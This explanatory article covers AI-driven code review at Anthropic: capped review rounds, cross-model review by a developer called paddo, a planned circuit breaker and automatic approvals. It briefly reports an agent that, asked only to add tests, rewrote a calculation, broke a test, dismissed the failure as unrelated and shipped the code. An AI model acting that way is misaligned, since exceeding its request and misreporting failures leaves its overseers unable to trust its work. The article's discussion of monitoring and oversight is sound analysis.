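After five rounds of review, about three bugs remain, and after ten, about one remains for every two such diffs. Each round before the tenth is likely to find a real bug, so an agent told to continue until the review is clean will take a long time. If its fixes also introduce new bugs, it may never finish.

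The 59% is a rough estimate of how much of the effort went into old bugs, because an old line can have a new bug if a recent edit elsewhere made it wrong.

Agents make this problem worse because they tend to act on every comment, including trivial ones a human author might ignore, and each new edit brings another review. In an example from the AI company Imbue (2026), an agent running Claude Opus had written a correct fix that passed every test, and a reviewer asked only for more tests. A weaker agent, running Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which broke an existing test. It dismissed the failure as unrelated and delivered the code.

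The Claude Code team responded with new rules for repeat reviews. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. @IT gives the results for internal pull requests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round of review and repair | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

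These numbers alone don't show that the new rules are better, since a reviewer that reported nothing would approve every diff immediately. The team therefore tracks both the number of rounds and the share of known bugs the reviewer catches, and its written priorities put catching bugs first. Anthropic suggests a milder rule to its customers: after the first review, report only important findings. Authors can then stop polishing names and comments, but a serious fault still blocks the merge.

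### Claude reviewing Claude

paddo's main objection is that the author, the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude. If Claude has a blind spot, five copies of Claude may share it. In his own tests, which replay real changes from a large project, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four of its runs. Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, every model from every laboratory failed.

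He therefore has a second model, such as Codex, Grok or Gemini, review changes after Claude does. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, his logs contain 51 second-model reviews that he could match to an earlier Claude review. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed against the code, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug made the program count a refund twice after the payment service failed to reply in time. Another let one user read someone else's files.

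The sample is small, and paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". The 51 reviews include repeated looks at the same work, and the serious bugs came from only about ten changes. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. Some of the bugs may not have existed when Claude reviewed the code, because paddo had added commits since then. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and he checked only some of them by hand.

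The logs also include no second review by Claude for comparison. His first reviews ran at medium effort, and another pass by the same model might have found some of these bugs. GitHub made a fairer comparison by giving each arrangement the same budget of $3 per review. On 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best arrangement with one model caught 61.3%. Adding the second model removed about an eighth of the misses (4.9 of 38.7 points), which is worth having, but the pair still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

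A second model also raises false alarms. About a quarter of the second model's findings in paddo's logs were wrong, and he relies on Claude to discard them. But Claude could discard a correct finding for the same reason it missed the bug.

Anthropic's process has some protection against a shared blind spot, because the tests don't depend on a model's opinion when they run, and people approve the riskier changes. The collection of past incidents should also expose a mistake that Claude keeps making, once it has caused trouble. paddo concedes that he has no comparable collection and doesn't know whether each of his extra reviewers is worth using. A second model would be most useful for a low-risk change with a new kind of fault, because these protections don't help much there and Claude may be the only reader before the merge.

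### The missing circuit breaker

The team wants a circuit breaker, a mechanism that automatically requires more human approvals if the revert rate or the incident rate rises. It doesn't have one yet, so people watch the rates on a dashboard and would have to tighten the rules themselves. The engineers want the circuit breaker in place before they let more changes merge with no person involved.

The breaker would be a scripted check on the whole process, and somebody would have to choose its threshold. Suppose the team normally reverts about 15 changes a week. If reverts are independent, chance alone will often move the weekly count by about four in either direction (the square root of 15). A breaker that tripped at 18 would often require approvals for no reason, while one that tripped at 30 would miss a serious decline. Reverts also come after the damage, so even a breaker with a good threshold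 would trip late.

More approvals will help only if the people giving them understand the code. Wang points out that review used to spread that understanding through the team. Nobody on the team now fully understands how Claude Code works, and the team thinks nobody needs to, because an engineer can get an explanation of any part from Claude within minutes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) takes its headline from this view. Explanations written on request will be more current than most documentation, but an engineer who approves a risky change based on Claude's account of it also depends on Claude to understand what they are approving.

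Anthropic now offers customers automatic approval. In March, it said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". In November, it released Claude Approvals, which can approve routine changes under a policy that the customer's team writes and keeps in its repository. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's own changes, a correction to documentation that had confused a customer. Code Review found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals approved the change, and it merged the same evening.

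Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals does not affect whether a change is merged. A team can then compare Claude's decisions with those of its own reviewers before relying on the tool. The most informative changes would be those that Claude would have approved but a person rejected, though a team with few risky changes might wait months to collect enough of them.
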